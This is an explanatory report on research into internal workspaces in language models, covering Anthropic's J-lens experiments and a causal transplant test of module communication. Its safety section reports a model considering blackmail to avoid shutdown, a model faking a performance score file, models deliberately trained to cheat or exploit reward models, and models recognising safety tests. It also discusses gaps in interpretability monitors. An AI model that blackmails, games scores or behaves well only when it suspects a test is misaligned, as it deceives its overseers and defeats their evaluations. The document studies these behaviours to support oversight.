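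*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. Gradient routing usually masks the signals between layers. This also changes the gradients of weights further back, and some of the weights that developers want to keep clean can still learn from the restricted data. Selective gradient masking lets the signals pass and blocks only the updates to the weights that will stay. It also sets the reserved weights to zero while the network processes harmless data. The rest of the network therefore has to learn to work without them, which should limit the damage when developers set them to zero permanently.

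Both methods require developers to decide in advance what to remove and to label the relevant training data, so they can't delete an ability that nobody thought of until the model was finished. An October 2026 experiment shows the problem with starting late. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* added removable experts to a mixture-of-experts model that had already completed pretraining, and applied the masking rule to hazardous material. After the researchers deleted the new experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, where guessing would give 25%. The mask had kept new hazardous material out of the original experts but had not removed what they had learned during pretraining, as in the last row of the table.

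The same study proposes a method called REX to move existing knowledge into the removable experts. It adds a mask on the experts' activity for general data, and a penalty that pushes the router to treat hazardous and general data differently. With only one of these additions, the model scored 65.9% or 70.2% after deletion, depending on which was used. It kept the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge when both were used. Deletion also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects. This is some evidence that the hazardous knowledge was gone, since further training that only suppressed the hazardous answers left those subjects intact. But the loss would be a drawback for a medical school that wanted to use the model for teaching.

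### The largest models tested

| Result | Largest model |
|---|---|
| A two-speed hierarchy beats an ordinary transformer of the same size by about 5 points | 27 million parameters |
| A simpler recursive network beats the two-speed hierarchy on ARC-AGI-1 | 7 million |
| Brain-like experts match or outperform comparable models | 3 billion |
| Ordinary models develop specialised neurons without brain-like parts | 123 billion |

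All the results that favour building in brain-like structure come from small networks, where training data or capacity was scarce and a helpful constraint could make a visible difference. The largest models in the table became specialised without having that structure built in.

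## A workspace found inside trained language models, July 2026

Large language models may develop a workspace without being designed to, just as they develop specialised neurons. Anthropic researchers reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that the company's Claude models contain a small set of representations that behave in several ways like the contents of a global workspace.

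Their clearest experiment used short prose passages that don't mention what language they are in. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and a question about it. The researchers swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French" and changed nothing else.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
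| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed one representation, which the model uses to name Spanish and reason about it but does not need to write it. The model continued in Spanish after the swap, so the swap cannot have erased everything the model represented about the language.

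### How the Jacobian lens works

To make such a swap, researchers first have to find the pattern for "Spanish". An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream partway through the network and converts it into words as if it had already reached the last layer. This works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, which encode information differently. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. For each layer ℓ it uses a matrix

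J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

and reads a vector h_ℓ as

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of numbers showing how a slight change in each entry of h_ℓ,t would change each entry of the final vector at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The norm function rescales a final vector, and the matrix W then turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores rank the words that h_ℓ,t disposes the model to say, now or later.

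The average runs over token positions and 1,000 short texts. Averaging separates the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of a concept in one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten texts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 5. On that text alone, the lens would give "eight". Over all ten, the average effect is 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so the lens gives "spider".

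Another method, the tuned lens, trains a converter to predict the model's final output from each layer. It predicts the output better than the J-lens, but this makes it worse at showing the intermediate steps. For one question, the answer was "red" because the question concerned the planet Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

Each token has its own J-lens vector v at each layer. The J-space is the set of all vectors of the form

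c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where no c is negative and at most k of them are above zero. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without these restrictions some combination of J-lens vectors would match any vector at all, and the J-space would include everything.

A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in a residual stream. In a simplified three-dimensional case, "Spanish" might point along the first dimension and "French" along the second. A residual stream of (3, 1, 7) would then become (1, 3, 7). The 7, which stands for everything else, would stay the same.

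### Report and deliberate control

The researchers tested for five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access in people. The first is that a person can report what is in the workspace. When the model silently chose a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said rugby.

That result is close to guaranteed, because the lens was built to find patterns that lead to particular words. In a better test, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Yet swapping this part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. The 5% fell to zero when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

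The second property is deliberate control. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of either task.

Some of this apparent control is only priming, since just mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. But when the model was told that the concept was irrelevant, the concept appeared much less often than when it was only mentioned, so the model has some real control.

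In another test, the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the lens, but the rest of the activity became hardly more Python-like on a separate measure. That measure did change when the code really was Python. The instruction therefore changed what the model held in the J-space but hardly changed how it represented the code.

### Silent reasoning and flexible reuse

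The third test used questions with an unstated step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the network, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative produced the matching answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

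Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's layers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then looked up how many legs it has. If the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for "6", so that the animal swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which result it replaced, as expected if later steps compute with those results. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Someone monitoring only the J-space would have seen the result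 of that addition but not how the model computed it.

The fourth property is flexible reuse, the closest of the five to broadcast. If many parts of the network use the same representation, one change to it should alter the answers to many questions. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. A larger test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

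Success rates varied widely around the average. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space in these questions, or the lens finds the wrong pattern for them. The evidence for broadcast is therefore strong for some kinds of content and missing for others.

### Selectivity

Fifth, the workspace handles only some of the model's work. The main evidence is the swap of Spanish for French. Across eight passages, the swap changed answers that named the language or reasoned from it on essentially every trial, but it hardly affected writing or spotting a foreign sentence. The word for the passage's language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks. Its presence therefore does not prove that the model is using it, and a monitor that only listed the words in the J-space would not show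 which ones the model was using.

In a second experiment, the length of a line entered the J-space only when the researchers asked about it. Claude can continue a text with line breaks in the right places, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

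### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed much of the J-space at once. At each token position, across a band of layers, they deleted the model's activity along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept activity along the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the test would measure reasoning rather than output.

| Little or no loss | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
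|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unspoken step (close to zero) |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries and translation |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Sonnets and analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Trivia questions and a simple cipher |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the results only partly match that interpretation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space, yet scores on trivia questions fell sharply. Language models are also highly practised at translation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor it.

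The damaged model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could store the intermediate results in the text instead.

Removing the J-space also made the models' descriptions of their own experience flat and mechanical, though still fluent. It had the same effect on their descriptions of how another person might feel on opening a letter, so the result concerns how the models write and is not good evidence that Claude has feelings.

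### Size, capacity and wiring

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity at any layer. It carries readable content from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the lens begins to show only the next token.

Typically, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but the J-space can hold fewer separate ideas than that. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any time across all layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. The J-space was probably holding the category "animal" through many related words. When the list switched to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour.

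Demanding tasks also competed for workspace capacity. Two concepts shared a token position about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and a sum in progress rarely shared one, and the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

The network's weights also seem to favour the J-space. Each layer contains a step that processes every token position separately, and in the middle layers this step amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads, the units that move information between positions, specialises in passing on J-space content. Disabling 1% of the heads in these layers changed the model's next word at only 5% of positions, but the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activity by the researchers fell from 54% to 9%. This supports the claim that J-space content is broadcast, without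 relying on swaps.

### Concealed intent and suspected tests

The J-space is useful for safety mainly because it can contain assessments that the model never writes down. In one test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

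The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the rest it still refused on ethical grounds. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly, though not mainly, on recognising the test. Safety tests that a model can recognise may give overly favourable results.

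During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The output alone revealed the deception, but the lens also gave an indication of intent.

Two deliberately corrupted models provide a harder test, because their behaviour on the prompts looked ordinary. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer harmless coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which almost never appeared for a comparison model. The other had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the reward models used to train it. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on ordinary questions such as 17 times 23, while the logit lens showed neither word.

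However, the deceptive words may partly reflect what the cheating model had read, so they do not necessarily reveal a plan. The model was first trained on documents that described cheating and only later learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and the words were already common after the first stage. An auditor would have to check whether the model had also begun to act on what it had read.

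False alarms are another problem. The researchers used the lens to score whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and compared the scores with a more compute-intensive method that describes a model's activity in sentences. The two agreed fairly well, but the other method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions, so even a 5% false-alarm rate for the lens score would produce about 4,700 false alarms. The lens uses little enough compute to pick out transcripts for closer review, but it can't reliably determine what a model intended.

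### Training a model on reflections it never has to write

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
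3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training did not correct the model's actions, and the later tests included no prompts to reflect. In one test, the model had to write a progress report partway through each of 27 long records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The other test gave the model 100 roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients pay more. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest).

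The researchers then checked whether the new contents of the J-space had caused the improvement. In both the original and the trained model, they removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active.

| Test | Original | Trained | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
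| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the removal eliminated most of the gain and did not affect the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked through those representations. The second test gives weaker evidence. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original's also rose, by 0.10, so part of the rise may be general damage. With the words removed from both, the trained model still led by 0.25, about three quarters of its earlier lead of 0.33, so most of that improvement must have come from something else.

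The method could be valuable because writing a principle is easier than demonstrating good behaviour in every situation. It could also make the J-space less useful for monitoring, because once a developer has trained a model to have "honest" in its J-space, the word is no longer independent evidence of honesty.

### What the lens can miss

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. It showed "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers tried a version with vectors for about 12,700 whole words, which handled long words much better but sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Another version produces short phrases, such as "personal leverage over him", but requires training two more models.

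A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. "User", "deceive" and "assistant" could describe a model that plans to deceive its user or one that has noticed its user trying to deceive it. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. In the first third of the network, the lens shows almost nothing, and the researchers do not know whether nothing reportable is there or the lens cannot detect it.

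The most serious gap for safety arises because the workspace is selective. As in LIDA, routine behaviour can bypass it, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful habit might too. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

### Dehaene and Naccache's comparison with the brain

Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment as outside experts, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept parallels in reportability, limited capacity, wide connections, flexible use, and the split between deliberate and automatic processing. They created the neuronal workspace theory, so they have a stake in the result, but they pressed the researchers on several differences.

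**Ignition** is all-or-none entry into the workspace. The first draft of the paper did not show it in Claude, and Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test. The researchers later added an experiment in which they blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's activity shifted smoothly with the blend. From the layer where the J-space becomes readable, it settled near one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally.

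The jump resembles ignition but is slightly different. The model had to choose between two readings of one word, whereas ignition determines whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested varying the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, which would be closer to the experiments on people. The jump also occurred in the model's activity outside the J-space, though a little later.

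**Recurrence.** Loops between brain areas keep a thought active and let it develop without new input. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a token, so information passes through the layers once. Dehaene and Naccache note two partial substitutes: successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The second carries little information because a whole pattern of activity is reduced to one token, although attention can also draw on the activity at earlier positions.

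In the theory, the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long fibres, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else. Claude also lacks clearly separate input processors that compete to enter the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache consider such implementation details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious. These details matter more to an engineer, who can't disconnect or seal off a direction like a separate component.

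Claude has no body and, like other ordinary language models, no enduring memory of events, though attention lets it retrieve anything in its context window more precisely than human working memory could. Its sense of self also differs from a person's, because it seems to develop separately from the workspace. The model already had a J-space after its initial training on text, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant.

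That later training added the assistant's own reactions. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the trained model's J-space held "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message, whereas the earlier version's held "pain". In another experiment, the researchers made the trained model begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The lens showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Dehaene and Naccache see preliminary signs of self-monitoring in such results, though any such monitoring does not reliably correct behaviour.

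### Other commentaries and replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) also includes a contribution by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Butlin and Long had earlier led a survey that derived possible indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. Researchers can check the J-space against such a list, but the result depends on the theory. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, requires feedback loops, which appears to rule out consciousness in an ordinary transformer. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

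The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. It includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internals to repeat the original experiments. The replication makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, but it covers only part of a very long list of results. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version that works on open models.

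### Working memory or workspace

A sceptic could accept all these experiments and still call the J-space only a working memory. It holds intermediate results such as 21 and 42 until the model uses them, and the model depends on it less when it can write those results down. Storing results is not enough to make something a workspace in Baars's sense, which also requires competition for entry and broadcast to many specialised processors.

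The evidence for broadcast is stronger than this objection implies. Swapping France for China changed the answers to several unrelated questions, and the network's weights amplify and pass on J-space content more than other content. The evidence for competition is weaker. Unrelated words displace one another, but Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that decides what enters the J-space, nor have they shown that the rest of the network consists of separate specialists. For now, it is safer to describe the J-space as "a working memory that many parts of the network can read".

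The structure's name matters little to an auditor, who needs to know which decisions depend on the J-space. The swaps and ablations show this for particular tasks.

### Whether designers still need to build a workspace

The finding weakens the argument that developers should build a workspace into AI because ordinary networks lack one. Training on text was enough to produce much of the same function, probably because a shared format helps a network combine information in new ways. Developers can study this structure in a model that already works well, without first showing that a new architecture performs as well.

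But nobody specified the limits of the J-space, so nobody can guarantee them. Every transformer layer can read the whole residual stream, and more than 90% of the stream's variance lies outside the J-space. Further training could also move a behaviour into or out of the J-space, as practice makes a skill automatic in people. A developer who relied on the J-space for monitoring would therefore have to repeat the swaps and ablations on each new version, for each kind of behaviour that mattered.

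In a designed workspace, such as the shared slots of Goyal and colleagues, the engineer chooses the capacity and can remove other routes between modules. Finding out whether the modules act on the workspace's contents still requires a separate causal test, such as replacing the contents with those from another run.

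## A causal test of whether a workspace is used, November 2026

In a November 2026 preprint, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu described a causal test of what a module does when another module broadcasts a message to it. The module might ignore the message, relay an answer that the other module has already worked out, or combine the message with information of its own. In Baars's theory, modules must combine information. For example, when the driver notices the ball, memory adds the fact that children run after balls.

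### Why accuracy and ablation cannot settle it

Suppose one module of a network tracks who is holding each object, and another tracks where each person is and produces the answers. Someone asks where the football is. If the first module broadcasts "Jeff" through the workspace, the second has to look up Jeff's location. But if the first module can also access the locations, it can broadcast the room, and the second only has to repeat it. Both networks answer correctly, and both fail when an experimenter disables the workspace, because the second module then receives no information about the football.

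He and Wu demonstrated the problem with four small networks. The wiring forced the receiving module to relay in two of them and to combine in the other two. All four answered every test question correctly with the message, and none got more than 27% right without it. Accuracy and ablation therefore did not distinguish the two kinds of network.

Earlier evidence for built-in workspaces often has this gap. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) disabled a four-slot workspace in small simulated agents, and measures of their access to information collapsed. The agents evidently needed the workspace, but the result doesn't show what they did with its contents. Phua also found that the broadcast amplified internal noise and made the agents fragile, which is evidence against the hope that a workspace alone makes a system robust.

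### Room, kitchen or hospital

He and Wu's main test replaces the message instead of removing it. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital, so the correct answer is "room". The researchers run the network on a second input, the donor, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They then copy the first module's message from the donor run into the original run. The second module still has the original locations, so its answer shows whether and how it used the message.

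| Answer after the transplant | What the second module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the new message |
| Kitchen | Relayed the answer from the donor run |
| Hospital | Combined the new message (Bill has the football) with its own record of where Bill is |

The test works only with a donor for which relaying and combining give different answers. A more common choice would be a donor that differs from the original in a single fact, so that Bill has the football but is still in the hospital. Relaying and combining would then both give "hospital".

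The transplant correctly identified the computation in all four small networks. The two relaying networks always gave the donor's answer, and the two combining networks always gave the combined answer.

### A model with split memories

The main model, AFGW, is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It answers questions about invented worlds that contain four people, four objects and four places. It has four modules. One can read only the records of who holds what, another can read only the records of where people are, and the other two cannot read any records. To produce each token of an answer, the modules go through four rounds of the following cycle:

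1. Each reading module forms queries from its own state and the latest broadcast, and uses them to look up its records.
2. Every module updates its state and writes a message.
3. The messages compete for the workspace. A softmax gives each one a weight, with an empty message as a fifth competitor, and the workspace takes the weighted sum.
4. Every module receives this sum at the start of the next round.

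For "Where is the football?", the location module gives the answer. The output depends on the question, the answer so far, and the location module's own state and lookups, with no direct connection to the workspace. Information about who holds the football can therefore reach the answer only if the location module uses the broadcast. Training rewarded correct final answers, and the researchers never specified what the modules should send one another.

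### The four tests

The first test measures how much the model depends on the workspace. Four trained copies correctly answered 98% of the held-out questions that needed both kinds of record. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 points. On questions that needed only one kind, accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points. The models relied on the workspace more than their design required. With it off, they got 21–27% of the questions that needed both kinds right, while the best possible guesser with only the answering module's records would have got 46–53% right.

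The second test, the transplant, produced the combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without intervention. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%. As a check, the researchers also transplanted the message from the last round, which arrives too late for any module to use, and every answer stayed the same.

The third test identifies the mechanism. He and Wu suspected that the message changes which record the location module looks up, so they recorded the module's queries in the original run and the transplant run, then tried each set of queries with each broadcast.

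| Broadcast | Location module's final queries | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
| Transplanted | From the transplant run | 97.2% |
| Transplanted | Original (restoration) | 0.4% |
| Original | From the transplant run (installation) | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries undid the transplant's effect on the answer in all but one of the 2,048 cases, even though the new message was still in the workspace. Installing the new queries with the old message in place reproduced the transplant's output, again in all but one case. The change in queries was therefore necessary and sufficient for the change in the answer. The second test was needed because restoring the old queries would also have undone the change if "hospital" required both the new queries and some other effect of the message. In that case, installing the new queries alone would not have produced "hospital".

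The queries seem to specify a particular person. Random changes as large as the restoration preserved at least 93% of the transplant's effect. When another donor gave the football to a third person, Cara, installing the queries from that transplant made the model give Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without intervention.

The fourth test checks whether one message can serve several modules, as a broadcast should. He and Wu trained a variant in which three receiving modules held information on people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one message made all three give their own combined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without it. The three modules never all copied the donor's answers.

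These results are strong evidence that AFGW's modules use the broadcast roughly as the theory describes, but they do not show that competition is needed. When the researchers fixed all the weights at one fifth, the models were about as accurate and still combined information. The main difference was that fixed weights spread the information over several rounds of messages, whereas learned competition concentrated it in one round. Competition might therefore make a workspace easier to monitor.

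### Models that ignored or relayed

Other models with a working workspace and near-perfect accuracy behaved quite differently.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct with workspace off | Result of the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFGW, four copies | 98% | 24% | Combined in 97% of cases |
| One module reads everything | 100% | 75% | Ignored in 100% |
| Location records scrambled in training | 99.8% | 9% | Relayed in 99.8% |
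| Same design, records intact | 100% | 24% | Combined in 100% |

The second row describes a model that read short stories with sentences such as "Anna picked up the milk." It had four modules, a competitive workspace and a broadcast to every module. But one module could read all the records, so it could work out who had the milk and then where that person was without help. Replacing the broadcast in every round changed none of 2,048 answers. The model still lost a quarter of its answers when the workspace was turned off, because its output stage read the workspace directly. An engineer who ran only this ablation might wrongly conclude that the modules were communicating.

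The last two rows describe a pair of models that differed only in their training data. In both, the module with information about who held each object could also read the locations. For one model, the researchers scrambled the location module's records during training, so that only the first module could work out the answer. At test time the records were correct again, but the location module still relayed the first module's answer. A standard transplant, using a donor that differed only in who held what, did not distinguish the two models, because both gave the donor's answer in all 512 cases.

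Scrambling records on only a quarter of the two-record questions during training was enough to produce this habit. Four further models trained this way relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. A real system might learn to relay in the same way if one of its sensors often failed during training. Relaying is not the default, though. When the records were intact, eight models in which one module could have computed the answer alone still combined in 97% of cases.

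### What a diagram of modules leaves out

Both models in the pair would look the same in an engineer's diagram. While running, their modules could affect one another only through the workspace, which is one of the conditions for checking modules separately. But when He and Wu changed the location module's records in 1,171 trials, the answer changed to match every time in the combining model and never in the relaying model. Correcting a wrong location in that module would therefore fix the combining model but do nothing for the relaying model.

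The difference also affects monitoring. In a relaying system, a monitor that could decode the workspace would find the finished answer there. In a combining system, it would find only part of what determines the answer, such as "Bill", and would also need the contents of the receiving module's memory.

Modules with assigned jobs can mislead in the same way. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) found this in neural module networks. To check the claim "all the dogs are black", one network was meant to find all the dogs in two pictures, pick out the black ones and compare the two counts. It correctly rejected the claim, but its finding module missed one of the dogs because it was also doing some of the filtering. Training the modules on their separate jobs made them perform those jobs much more faithfully, with little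 loss of accuracy.

Limiting the connections between modules is a weak way to make them specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, gave each of two connected networks a handwritten digit. The task required the networks to share only whether each digit was odd or even. By two of three measures, they began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) instead encourages specialisation during training by concentrating each input on a few modules and different inputs on different modules.

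### Pretrained models and other routes

AFGW's split memories make the tests unusually clean. In most networks, information can travel by several routes, so ablation can make a workspace look less important than it is. He and Wu added a second connection between the two reading modules and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples. In the two resulting models, switching it off at test time reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But a transplant still produced 76 and 134 new combined answers, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes to the message. The models therefore used the workspace when it was on, even though they could manage without it.

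The researchers also tried the second and third tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first answered a question about ownership with a name, then received a table of locker codes and had to give the code for that name. Replacing the name's internal representation with one from another input raised combined answers from 12 to 71 of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, restoring the original attention pattern undid the change and installing the new one reproduced it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which token carried the message because the model had just written it. In a hidden workspace, they would first have to find the message and the parts of the network that read it.

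Others have begun to test the internal messages that some language agents exchange in place of text. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the message about one problem with a message about another. On school mathematics problems, agents built on Qwen3-4B scored 1 point lower with messages than without. A message about the wrong problem lowered the score by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. On competition problems, messages raised the score by 15 points, but 8.33 of those remained when the message was about a different problem. The samples were small, at 100 and 60 problems. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran similar swaps and found that the importance of the right message depended on whether the receiver needed information that only the sender had.

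These swaps can show that a receiver uses a message's content without showing how. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) divided the two facts needed for each science question between two agents. The receiving agent got 72.6% of the questions right without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages about other questions. The content mattered, but the sender also saw the question and the possible answers, and the researchers had trained its messages to preserve the correct option. The receiver may therefore have combined the two facts or relayed the sender's guess.

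He and Wu's evidence comes mostly from tiny models in an artificial world, and their preprint is too recent for other researchers to have checked it thoroughly. As a next step, they suggest applying the tests to workspaces found in large models, such as Claude's J-space, where the same information may travel by many routes. The transplant test also needs questions for which ignoring, relaying and combining give three different answers, all known in advance. Such questions are easy to write about a football but much harder to write about whether an agent's plan would harm someone.
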